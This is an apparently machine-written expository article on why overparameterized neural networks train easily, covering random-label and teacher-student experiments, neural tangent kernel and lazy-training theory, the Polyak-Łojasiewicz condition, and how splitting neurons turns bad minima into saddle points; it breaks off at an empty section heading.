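# Why overparameterization helps neural networks train: the competing explanations and the experiments that test them

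## What overparameterization means and what has to be explained

A neural network is a function that computes an output from an input and a set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to make the outputs match a set of examples. An overparameterized network has more parameters than it needs to fit those examples exactly. Engineers routinely build such networks, partly because they have found that large networks are easier to train than small ones. Training a small network often fails to find an exact fit even when one exists. The same procedure, starting from random parameter values, usually leaves a larger network with almost no error on its examples. Researchers still disagree about why the extra parameters help.

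### A two-layer network and how it trains

The effect already appears in a network with one hidden layer, which most authors count as two layers (hidden and output). The input x is a list of d numbers. Each of m hidden neurons multiplies the input by its own weights w, adds a number b (its bias), and passes on the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. This rule is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The output is a weighted sum of what the neurons pass on:

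f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘ·max(0, wₘ·x + bₘ)

The number m is the width. Each neuron has d weights, a bias and an output weight, so the network has m(d + 2) parameters. With 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a small image, a network of width 100 has 78,600 parameters.

The training loss measures how far the outputs lie from the targets y. For numerical targets it is usually half the sum of the squared errors, L = ½ Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Gradient descent starts from random parameters, computes how the loss changes with each of them (the gradient), and moves them all a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, repeating this until the loss stops falling. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a few randomly chosen examples at each step, which takes less computation but makes the steps noisy. Both methods use only the local slope, so they can stop at a bad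 local minimum, a point where no small change lowers the loss although much better parameters exist elsewhere.

A case with two examples shows how this happens. The target is 1 at both x = −1 and x = 1. The network has two neurons without biases and with output weights fixed at 1, so f(x) = max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x). The weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1 fit both examples. But suppose gradient descent starts at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.2. At x = 1 the output is 0.7, an error of 0.3. At x = −1 both neurons are off, so the output is 0 and the error is 1. The loss is ½(0.09 + 1) = 0.545. A step of size 0.1 moves the weights to 0.53 and 0.23 and lowers the loss to about 0.529. Further steps fit the example at x = 1, and the loss levels off at 0.5. The example at x = −1 never changes the weights, because a neuron that is off has zero gradient. SGD gets stuck for the same reason, since the weights stay the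 same whenever it draws that example.

With small steps, training fails in this case only if all the weights start with the same sign. If each sign is a coin flip, that happens half the time at width 2, once in 16 times at width 5 and once in 512 times at width 10. Extra neurons help here by making a good start more likely. In real networks, neurons share examples and affect one another's gradients, and it is much less clear what the extra neurons do.

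### Three questions

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) separates three problems that discussions of large networks often confuse: representation, optimization and generalization. For overparameterized networks, representation is the question of whether some choice of parameters gives zero training loss, optimization is whether gradient descent reaches it, and generalization is whether the resulting network works on new data.

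Some setting of the weights usually fits the training data, even in a network with relatively few weights. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2N + d weights can fit any labels on N distinct examples with d inputs each. For 4,000 examples with 784 inputs, that is 8,784 weights. In their construction, all the hidden neurons share one direction in input space, and the examples fall in order along it. The biases place one neuron's switching point just before each example. Each example therefore switches on one new neuron, whose output weight can correct the output there without changing it for earlier examples. The construction doesn't use gradient descent, so the proof gives no reason to think that training would find such a solution.

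Gradient descent is a local method, and the training loss can have bad minima, yet in large networks gradient descent seldom stops at one. Golikov (2019), in *An essay on optimization mystery of deep learning*, calls this the "optimization mystery" and distinguishes it from the "generalization mystery", which concerns new data. The subject here is the optimization mystery.

Authors also use "overparameterized" in two senses, which matters when comparing their results. Here it means that a network has more parameters than it needs to fit the training data. The other sense is overspecification, which means that a network has more neurons than the smallest network that can represent the target function, regardless of the amount of data. A six-neuron network that learns to copy a four-neuron network from a thousand examples with slightly noisy labels is overspecified. It is not overparameterized,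 because it has too few parameters to fit all the noisy labels exactly. A 1,000-neuron ReLU network that learns ten points on a sine curve is overparameterized. It is not overspecified, because its output is made of straight pieces, and no finite number of them equals a sine curve. *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization* (Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner, 2026) treats the two as independent thresholds and argues that the shape of the loss surface changes when a widening network crosses either one.

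The interpolation threshold is the network size at which training first fits all the training data. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) trained two-layer networks on 4,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes. Training error reached zero near 40,000 parameters, or a width of about 50. The threshold depends on the training procedure as well as on what the network can represent. Belkin and colleagues note that SGD is highly sensitive to its starting point below the threshold, so enlarging a small network does not always lower its training loss.

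The same experiments made double descent widely known. As a network grows toward the threshold, its error on new data falls and then rises to a peak. Beyond the threshold, the error falls again, typically below its earlier low point. Belkin and colleagues suggest that larger networks can represent smoother functions that fit the data exactly, and that training tends to find them. Double descent concerns error on new data, so explaining it does not necessarily explain why training reached zero loss.

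### The facts to explain

The best-known demonstration of how easily large networks train comes from the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set with 50,000 training images in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. The images then carried no information about their labels, and a network could fit them only by memorizing. Zhang and colleagues expected training to fail or to slow down badly. They kept the settings that they had used for the true labels, and the networks fitted the random ones almost perfectly:

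| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 99.82% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons | 1,735,178 | 100% |
| One hidden layer of 512 neurons | 1,209,866 | 99.34% |

All four scored about 10% on new images, the rate of guessing. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on true labels. Networks also reached zero training error when trained on random noise instead of images. A larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels on ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories. The one clear failure was AlexNet, which did not converge on random labels when Zhang and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

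These results rule out the idea that gradient descent succeeds only because natural labels follow simple patterns. They are weaker evidence about the effect of size, because every network in the table had at least 24 parameters per training image. Golikov varied the width of a convolutional network trained on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images by multiplying the number of filters in each layer, the convolutional counterpart of neurons, by a width factor. Training reached a perfect fit, and wider networks needed fewer steps. Each step takes more computation in a wider network, so fewer steps don't necessarily mean less time.

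Neither experiment shows a small network failing to find a perfect solution that is known to exist. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) does, using a teacher-student experiment, in which one network (the student) learns to copy another (the teacher). The teacher sums the outputs of k ReLU neurons whose weight vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. The student also sums the outputs of ReLU neurons, but has n of them. When n is at least k, the student can copy the teacher exactly, so any failure to do so is a failure of optimization.

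Their loss is the expected squared difference between the two networks over all inputs from a Gaussian distribution. It has an exact formula, so the experiment involves no training sample and no sampling noise. What the paper calls over-parameterization is therefore overspecification. For each k up to 20 and each n from k to 20, Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent 1,000 times from random starting points until the gradient had almost vanished. They then used a computer-assisted proof to check that the suspicious endpoints lay next to true local minima with a loss above zero. The proof succeeded for all but a small fraction of them. These are the shares of runs that ended at such a minimum:

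| Teacher neurons (k) | n = k | n = k + 1 | n = k + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | none |
| 16 | 85.1% | 18% | none |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | not run |
| 20 | 94% | not run | not run |

A student with as many neurons as its teacher nearly always fails on the larger teachers. With one extra neuron, it rarely fails on teachers of up to 12 neurons, but about half the runs still get stuck at k = 19. With two extra neurons, Safran and Shamir found no failures. For k = 18, those two neurons increase the number of weights by 11%, from 324 to 360. However, no failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and the failure rate with one extra neuron (middle column) rises steeply with k. Safran and Shamir acknowledge that bad minima might reappear at n = k + 2 for larger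 teachers.

At the bad minima, the student comes close to matching the teacher. In the one found for k = 6, five student neurons each point roughly along a different teacher neuron, and all five also lean a little toward the sixth. The remaining student neuron points away from the sixth. In effect, one teacher neuron is spread over five student neurons, and no small change to the student improves the result.

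An explanation of why overparameterization helps therefore has to cover surpluses of parameters of very different sizes. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) point out in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* that the popular theory of very wide networks applies only to a very large surplus, so it cannot explain why one or two extra neurons make such a difference. More than one explanation may be correct, each for its own range of sizes.

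### How far this applies to language models

Large language models have billions of parameters, but most of their training does not fit the description above. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Most pretraining is planned as a single pass over that text, as Min (2026) notes in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*. There are also far more training tokens than parameters. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. By training models on random strings, they estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 8-billion-parameter model could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, while its training data take up about 7 terabytes.

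The training loss therefore stays far from zero. In *Nothing from Something* (2026), two models the size of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) finished pretraining with losses of 2.9 and 2.99, which correspond to giving the correct next token a probability of about 5% (geometric mean). Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, found that after pretraining, a language model's loss on its training data closely matches the average uncertainty of its own predictions. For such a model, a loss near zero would mean near certainty about every next token. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) goes further and places language modeling in the underparameterized regime.

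Explanations that depend on fitting every example therefore do not cover ordinary pretraining. Explanations of how extra neurons help training escape poor solutions may partly apply, since they do not need the loss to reach zero. Safran and Shamir study the loss over an unlimited supply of inputs, which in this respect is closer to a single pass through fresh text than the random-label experiment is. But nobody knows the smallest network that could represent the distribution of human text, so it is hard to say whether a language model is overspecified.

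Training in a single pass is also becoming less common as good text runs short. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) reports that the developers of OLMo 3 allowed 4 to 7 passes over some of their data, and that Phi-4 gained from up to 12 passes over synthetic data. In Min's experiments on a fixed pool of one billion tokens, a model with 153 million parameters kept improving on held-out text for up to 240 passes. Fine-tuning, the later training on smaller and more specialized sets, is even closer to the classical setting. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that, for long examples of worked-out reasoning, many passes over a small set can beat one pass over a larger set. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists the theory of training over several passes among its open problems.

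### The proposed explanations

- When a network is very wide, its weights barely move during training, and it behaves almost like a linear model, for which gradient descent on the squared error has no bad minima.
- Adding a neuron can turn a bad minimum into a saddle point, from which the loss still falls in some direction.
- On the lottery-ticket account, a larger network contains more small subnetworks, and so is more likely to contain one whose starting weights let it learn the task.
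- Neurons may also race each other to fit the data, in which case extra width makes it more likely that some start well placed and outgrow the rest.
- A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is a simple affine function on each, and more neurons place more of the boundaries near the data, where they can improve the fit.
- Implicit regularization is the tendency of gradient descent, and of the noise in SGD, to prefer some zero-loss solutions to others, which bears more directly on which solution training finds than on whether it finds one.

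## Very wide networks train almost like linear models

The most fully developed explanation for why very wide networks train easily is that they behave almost like linear models during training. A linear model computes a weighted sum of fixed features of the input, and its parameters are the weights. With squared error, its training loss has no bad minima. A neural network is not linear in its parameters, but any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough neighborhood of parameter values. If a network can fit its data without leaving such a neighborhood, gradient descent meets no bad minimum. A very wide network can do this because it has so many weights that small changes to each add up to the change in output needed to fit the data.

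### The neural tangent kernel

Take N training examples and write r for the list of errors, rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ, so that the loss is L = ½‖r‖². Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It moves each parameter w at the rate −∂L/∂w, which equals −Σⱼ rⱼ ∂f(xⱼ)/∂w. The output on example i then changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all parameters, of ∂f(xᵢ)/∂w times the speed of that parameter. Putting the two together gives

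drᵢ/dt = −Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ rⱼ, with Kᵢⱼ = Σ_w (∂f(xᵢ)/∂w)(∂f(xⱼ)/∂w)

or, in short, dr/dt = −Kr. The N × N matrix K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Its entry Kᵢⱼ records how a gradient step on example j changes the output on example i. The equation holds for networks of any size, but K depends on the current parameters and so changes as they move.

The loss falls at the rate rᵀKr. An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors that K multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue. The eigenvalues of K are never negative. If they all stay at or above some positive λ during training, then rᵀKr is at least λ‖r‖², which is 2λL, so the loss shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2λt). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that when K is constant, the errors split into one component per eigenvector, and each component decays at its own rate.

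Suppose two examples have the kernel K = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]. After rescaling, the kernel of an infinitely wide network on two inputs of length one has this form, according to *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (Marreddy and Liu, 2026). The off-diagonal entry is the cosine of the angle between the two examples' gradients, which is 60 degrees here. Equal errors, (1, 1), decay at rate 1.5 because a step that reduces the error on one example also reduces it on the other. Opposite errors, (1, −1), decay at rate 0.5 because the two steps partly cancel.

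If training starts with errors of 1 and 0, half of each pattern is present:

r₁ = ½(e^(−1.5t) + e^(−0.5t)) and r₂ = ½(e^(−1.5t) − e^(−0.5t))

At t = 1 the errors are 0.41 and −0.19, so the fit to the second example, which was perfect at the start, has got worse. By t = 4 the errors are 0.07 and −0.07, and only the slow pattern is left. The loss still falls, from 0.5 at the start to 0.10 at t = 1 and 0.005 at t = 4.

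### How a small model stalls

When a model has fewer parameters than training examples, K has a zero eigenvalue, and the error in that direction may not shrink at all. For instance, a model with one parameter w might output w on one training example and w² on another. If the targets are 1.5 and 2.25, w = 1.5 fits both. The derivatives of the outputs are 1 and 2w, so K = [[1, 2w], [2w, 4w²]], which has eigenvalues 1 + 4w² and 0 for every w.

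At w = −1 the outputs are −1 and 1, and the errors are −2.5 and −1.25. Increasing w would improve the first output and worsen the second. These effects on the loss cancel, so the gradient is zero even though the loss is 3.9. Gradient descent with small steps converges to w = −1 from any starting point below −0.5.

The same thing can happen to any model with fewer parameters than examples, because a kernel built from p parameters has at most p nonzero eigenvalues. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) point out in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* that some choice of labels then makes the gradient zero while the loss is still positive.

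Having as many parameters as examples is not sufficient, however. The two-neuron network in the previous section met that condition, but when both weights were positive, neither neuron responded to the example at x = −1, and the kernel was [[2, 0], [0, 0]], with the example at x = 1 listed first. In a wider version of that network, the first diagonal entry is the number of neurons with positive weights, and the second is the number with negative weights. With 1,000 neurons, both numbers will almost certainly be near 500.

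*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Karhadkar and colleagues on mildly overparameterized ReLU networks. For most patterns of active and inactive neurons, these networks have parameter settings at which K has no zero eigenvalue. A guarantee that training succeeds also requires K to keep this property throughout training.

### Why width keeps the kernel nearly constant

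In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) study a two-layer ReLU network without biases. They randomly fix each output weight at +1 or −1, train only the hidden weights, and divide the output by √m, where m is the width. Because the random signs mostly cancel, dividing by √m is enough to keep the starting output at a moderate size.

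Suppose the network's output on an input of length 1 must rise by 1, and about half the neurons are active on that input. At width 100, there are 50 active neurons. Each changes the output by 0.1 for every unit its weights move along the input, so each must move by 0.2. At width 10,000, there are 5,000 active neurons with an effect of 0.01 each, so each needs to move by only 0.02. The movement of each neuron shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the width, but the total distance in parameter space stays at about 1.4 because more neurons move.

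In this network, Kᵢⱼ is the inner product of the two inputs times the share of neurons that are on for both. The kernel changes only when a neuron switches on or off for some example, which requires its starting value on that example to be closer to zero than the distance it moves. If starting values are normally distributed, about 16% are close enough to switch for a move of 0.2, and 1.6% for a move of 0.02.

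Width also makes the starting kernel predictable, since each entry averages over many random neurons. For two inputs of length one with inner product c, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) gives the infinite-width entry as c(π − arccos c)/2π. If the two inputs are 60 degrees apart, the kernel is [[1/2, 1/6], [1/6, 1/2]], with eigenvalues 2/3 and 1/3.

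### The first guarantees

Du and colleagues turned this into a proof. While the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above half its infinite-width value λ₀, the errors shrink exponentially, so fast that the weights don't move far. This small movement in turn keeps the eigenvalue above λ₀/2, provided that the farthest any neuron can move is less than the distance that could bring the eigenvalue down to λ₀/2. Leaving out constants and the failure probability, the first distance is N/(λ₀√m) and the second is λ₀/N², so the width m must exceed roughly N⁶/λ₀⁴.

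Du and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, gradient descent drives the loss of a network with width of order N⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) to zero exponentially fast, for any labels of bounded size. The proof requires that no two inputs be parallel, which ensures that λ₀ is positive. In a simulation with 1,000 random inputs and random labels, wider networks trained faster, fewer neurons switched, and the largest movement of any neuron was smaller.

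A month later, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, proved a convergence guarantee for deep ReLU networks. It covers gradient descent and SGD, squared error and classification, and fully connected, convolutional and residual networks. The width must be at least a polynomial in the number of examples, the number of layers and the inverse of the smallest distance between two inputs. They did not specify the exponents and acknowledged that the polynomials are large, mainly because their worst-case analysis has to handle the kink in the ReLU.

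*Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reached a similar result at about the same time. According to Allen-Zhu and colleagues, its result requires smooth neurons, and its bound on training time for fully connected networks grows exponentially with depth.

### How much width the proofs need

For 1,000 examples, N⁶ is 10¹⁸ neurons, before the factor of 1/λ₀⁴. *Quadratic number of nodes is sufficient to learn a dataset* (2019) calls the early bounds too loose, because gradient descent easily finds zero-loss solutions with far fewer neurons, and lowers the requirement to order N². *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) reports that Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2020) showed it is enough for the square root of the number of parameters to exceed N. For 1,000 examples with 1,000 inputs each, that means about 1,000 neurons.

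Even this bound is far above what networks need in practice. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, it requires 2.5 billion parameters, but Zhang and colleagues' network with one hidden layer fitted nearly all the random labels with about 2,000 times fewer.

Classification allows much smaller widths under extra assumptions. Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved a training guarantee for two-layer networks that requires the width to grow only as a power of the logarithm of N. Their result uses the logistic loss, a standard loss for yes-or-no labels. *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues (2021) with a similar bound for deep networks when a margin separates the classes. There is no reason to expect a wide margin when labels are random, so these bounds are less informative about that case, which is the hardest.

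Two papers from 2026 drop the requirement that the weights stay near their starting values, but each has a drawback. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise and a penalty on large weights to gradient flow. It bounds how far the noisy process can drift from the distribution of its starting weights, and shows that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue probably stays positive even as individual weights move away from their starting values.

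For well-spread inputs and starting outputs of moderate size, their conditions amount to a width of about N², up to logarithmic factors. The expected loss then falls exponentially to a floor above zero. Less noise lowers the floor but requires more width. For shallow networks, they prove that the loss converges to zero if the noise is eventually removed.

*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) allows some layers to be narrow, but it proves only that training comes close to a point with zero gradient, where the loss can still be above zero.

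### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition

Near-linearity is more than the argument requires. The exponential fall in the loss depended on only one fact about K, that its smallest eigenvalue stayed above zero, and K can change a great deal without violating it. Liu and colleagues build a more general theory on this point. They use a version of a condition that Polyak and Łojasiewicz studied independently. In one convenient form, it requires that throughout some region

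‖∇L‖² ≥ 2μL

for a positive constant μ. In words, the squared length of the gradient is at least proportional to the loss. For squared error, ‖∇L‖² equals rᵀKr, so the condition holds wherever the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least μ. Allen-Zhu and colleagues' proof rests on an inequality of the same kind.

Under this condition, the loss is zero wherever the gradient is zero, which rules out bad minima and saddle points with positive loss. The condition also limits the parameters' path under gradient flow to a length of at most ‖r(0)‖/√μ, where r(0) is the list of starting errors. If the condition holds within that distance of the starting point, the region contains a solution and gradient flow reaches one. Bad minima outside the region don't affect this result. Liu and colleagues prove corresponding results for gradient descent and SGD with steps of finite size.

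None of this requires the loss to be convex, or bowl-shaped. Consider a model with two parameters that outputs w₁² + w₂² on a single example with target 1. Its loss is ½(w₁² + w₂² − 1)², which is zero on a circle of radius 1. A convex loss would also be zero everywhere on a straight line between two solutions, but the line between (1, 0) and (−1, 0) passes through the origin, where the loss is ½. Lines between neighboring solutions also pass inside the circle, where the loss is positive, so the loss is not convex even very close to a solution.

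Yet K = 4(w₁² + w₂²) is at least 1 everywhere more than half a unit from the origin. From any starting point in that region, gradient flow goes straight to the circle. It can get stuck only at the origin.

In larger models with p parameters and N examples, the solutions typically form curved surfaces of dimension p − N. *Fit without fear* (2021) concludes that convexity, even close to a solution, cannot be the basis of a theory of overparameterized training. The solutions often form one connected set, like the circle, but if the model outputs w₁w₂ and the target is 1, they lie on two separate curves. Liu and colleagues therefore allow for several surfaces. The guarantee only needs a solution close enough to the starting point.

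They also explain why more surplus parameters should help. The set of points where K has a zero eigenvalue typically has p − N + 1 fewer dimensions than the parameter space, so it takes up less of the space as p grows. In the circle example, p − N + 1 is 2, and the set is a single point in a plane.

A calculation with random matrices suggests that moving a little way past the minimum number of parameters could speed up training a great deal. Liu and colleagues quote a bound on the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of K when all the derivatives are independent normal random numbers. The expected logarithm of the ratio is below 2 log(p/(p − N + 1)) + 5. For 1,000 examples, that limits the typical ratio to about 37 million with 1,001 parameters, and to about 600 with 2,000. The derivatives of a real network are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

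Liu and colleagues prove that the condition holds for neural networks around a random starting point if every hidden layer is wide enough. Their width bound grows only linearly with N, but it also contains an inverse power of μ whose exponent increases with depth. They prove this for smooth neurons and expect the result to extend to ReLU. The proof also covers networks that apply a nonlinear function to their final output. Gradient descent still converges exponentially in these networks, although their kernels are generally not close to constant even at great width.

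A relaxed version of the condition requires the inequality only while the loss is above some threshold ε. This version can hold for a model with slightly too few parameters to fit the data exactly, in which case the loss falls quickly to ε.

More recently, researchers have looked for regions where the condition holds in networks of ordinary width. In *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025), the required width does not grow with the number of examples, but the guarantee covers only training inside such a region. *A Local Polyak-Lojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (2025) proves a local form of the condition for networks without nonlinear neurons. According to that paper, most earlier proofs of fast convergence relied on strong assumptions, such as infinite width or infinitely small steps.

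### Lazy training and its poor results

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) used the name "lazy training" for the regime in which a model behaves like its linear approximation at the starting point. They showed that almost any model whose output starts at zero can enter this regime, even without great width, if its output is multiplied by a large number α. A tiny change in the parameters then changes the output a lot, so the model can fit its data before its derivatives have changed noticeably. The parameters move by an amount proportional to 1/α.

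For the same reason, a very wide network becomes lazy when its output is divided by √m. Dividing by m instead leads to the mean-field limit, in which the neurons' weights still change substantially during training, however wide the network is.

Chizat and colleagues then tested whether good image classifiers train this way. They widened two standard convolutional networks, VGG-11 by a factor of seven or eight in each layer and ResNet-18 by a similar factor, and trained them on CIFAR-10. For the lazy versions they set α to 10⁷. After training, essentially all neurons in the lazy networks were active on the same inputs as at the start, which confirmed that these networks had stayed close to linear.

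| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet-18, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Linear methods with hand-designed or random features score 82% to 84% on the same images, so the inability to learn features does not fully explain the lazy networks' lower test accuracy. The training accuracies are less well known but matter more for explaining why training succeeds. A lazy network with many more parameters than examples amounts to a linear system that should have an exact solution, yet training did not come close to finding it.

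Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that some eigenvalues of the kernel are so much smaller than others that the corresponding errors hardly shrink in a reasonable time. They stopped training when test accuracy leveled off, so a much longer run might have fitted more of the data. Still, near-linearity can't explain why the standard networks fitted nearly all of it.

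Marreddy and Liu found a related gap between theory and practice when they trained a five-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The loss fell quickly, while the bound based on the smallest eigenvalue stayed almost flat. They found that this happened because the labels lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Outside the top few, the squared component of the labels along an eigenvector is roughly proportional to the square of its eigenvalue.

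This makes sense if similar images tend to have similar labels. For two nearly identical inputs, the eigenvalue for the pattern (1, −1) is very small, but if their labels agree, there is little error in that pattern to remove. A bound that uses all the eigenvalues matched the observed training curve closely. Random labels lack this structure, yet they slowed training by only a small constant factor in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

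### What the kernel theory can explain

Defenders of the theory can reply that good networks may leave the lazy regime and still keep the property that makes training succeed. Liu and colleagues note that exponential convergence doesn't require a nearly constant kernel. In Tsipory and colleagues' experiments, the network's derivatives changed during training, which their proof allows.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues offer some evidence from ordinary training. They trained a 19-layer network on CIFAR-10 and plotted the loss around SGD's path at six points between epochs 5 and 160. The weights had moved further than the theory allows, but the gradient remained large enough, and a step against it still lowered the loss. The plots show only two directions out of millions and come from a run that succeeded, so they can't establish that the condition held throughout.

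The theory explains why a sufficiently large network can fit arbitrary labels, including random ones, and why gradient descent finds such a fit without a special starting point. No other account has a comparable proof. The theory also shows one way a small network can fail, which is that the corrections for different examples cancel and leave an error that no small change to the weights can reduce.

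The near-linear explanation helps much less with Safran and Shamir's teacher-student experiments, where one or two extra neurons accounted for nearly all the improvement. The student in those experiments has to match its teacher on infinitely many inputs. Any finite student has fewer parameters than inputs to match, so its kernel always has zero eigenvalues, and the argument from the smallest eigenvalue gives no guarantee.

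Chizat and colleagues ran a similar test, in which a student with 50 neurons learned from a teacher with three, using fresh random inputs at every step. Large starting weights made the student lazy, and SGD settled at a loss well above zero. With small starting weights, the neurons could move freely and the student learned the teacher's function well.

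## Added neurons turn bad minima into saddle points

An explanation of the teacher-student experiments must work even when a network gains only one or two neurons. One such explanation is that a bad minimum in a small network's training loss reappears in the loss of every wider network, but usually as a saddle point, where the gradient is zero and the loss still falls in some directions. Fukumizu and Amari (1999) proved the main results in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, before the current interest in large networks.

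### Splitting a neuron

Write σ for the activation function, the rule that each neuron applies to its weighted input, and treat the bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Suppose that training has stopped at a point with zero gradient, where the errors are rᵢ. For a neuron with input weights w and output weight a, this means that

Σ rᵢ σ(w·xᵢ) = 0 and a Σ rᵢ σ′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ = 0

The first expression is the gradient for the output weight, and the second is the gradient for the input weights.

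We can replace the neuron with two copies that share the input weights w and have output weights γa and (1 − γ)a. The output weights still add up to a, so the network computes the same function and makes the same errors. The gradient for each copy's output weight is the first expression, which is zero. The gradients for the copies' input weights are γ and 1 − γ times the second expression, so they are zero too. The other neurons' gradients don't change. This holds for every value of γ, so one stationary point of the small network becomes a line of stationary points in the larger one.

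To see whether the loss can fall from there, move the first copy's input weights by (1 − γ)δ and the second copy's by −γδ, which leaves them δ apart. To first order, the two moves cancel in the output. The second-order effects remain, and they change the loss by approximately

½ γ(1 − γ) δᵀCδ, with C = a Σ rᵢ σ″(w·xᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ

Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, call C the inner Hessian. (The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.) Moving a single neuron usually cannot lower the loss even when C has a negative eigenvalue, because the move also changes the output to first order, which adds a positive term to the loss. Moving two copies of the neuron in opposite directions avoids this term.

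For example, a network with one neuron that squares its weighted input, f(x) = (w·x)², can have a bad local minimum. The three training examples are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 1), all with target 1, and the weights w = (0, 1) fit all three. The bad local minimum is at w = (1, 0), where the outputs are 1, 1 and 0, the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is zero. Moving to w = (1, 0.1) raises the third output to 0.01 but changes the first two to 1.21 and 0.81, so the loss rises to 0.53.

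We can split the neuron into two copies, each with an output weight of ½, and move their input weights to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The first two outputs become 1.01 and the third becomes 0.01, so the loss falls to 0.49. Gradient descent on the input weights then reduces the loss to zero.

### When part of the line stays a minimum

The factor γ(1 − γ) is positive when γ lies between 0 and 1, and negative outside that range. If C has both positive and negative eigenvalues, the whole line consists of saddle points. If all its eigenvalues are positive, the points with γ between 0 and 1 are still local minima, and the rest of the line consists of saddle points. If all are negative, the points with γ between 0 and 1 are saddle points, and those with γ outside that range are local minima. Fukumizu and Amari proved this rule for minima of the small network at which the loss curves upward in every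 direction.

In the squaring example, C has eigenvalues 0 and −2. With output weights of ½ and ½, the loss can fall. With output weights of 2 and −1, the network computes the same function but is at a local minimum.

Ding and colleagues extend the rule to any number of copies. If all the eigenvalues of C are positive, the split point is a minimum exactly when every copy has a positive share of the output weight. If all are negative, it is a minimum exactly when one copy has a positive share and all the others have negative shares. They also prove that splitting a neuron at a saddle point gives only saddle points.

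Splitting does not help if small changes to the neuron's weights leave its output unchanged on every example. The first section's two-neuron ReLU network has a similar problem. It got stuck because neither neuron responded to the example at x = −1, and copies of those neurons would not respond either. The network needs a neuron with a negative weight, which drawing weights at random can produce.

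How often the exception matters depends on the network. With one input and no bias, C is a single number, so unless it is zero, part of the line always consists of minima. Fukumizu and Amari fitted one neuron to 100 slightly noisy examples of a function that two neurons can represent. They then split the neuron into equal halves and tested a million random points nearby, all of which had a higher loss. A two-neuron network can therefore get stuck on a task that it has enough neurons to learn.

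Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, trained many networks of one to five neurons on a task with two inputs. Without biases, 10% to 30% of runs ended on a stretch of such minima. Almost none of these stretches remained when they added biases, probably because a bias gives C an extra row and column, which makes eigenvalues of both signs more likely.

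The formula for C requires a smooth activation function, and the second derivative of the ReLU is zero everywhere except at its kink. But in Safran and Shamir's teacher-student problem, the loss is an average over Gaussian inputs, which smooths out the kinks. Safran and colleagues proved that splitting a neuron in this problem turns a bad minimum into a saddle point. Their proof requires a condition on the lengths of the student's weight vectors, which they checked numerically.

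### Escape dimensions

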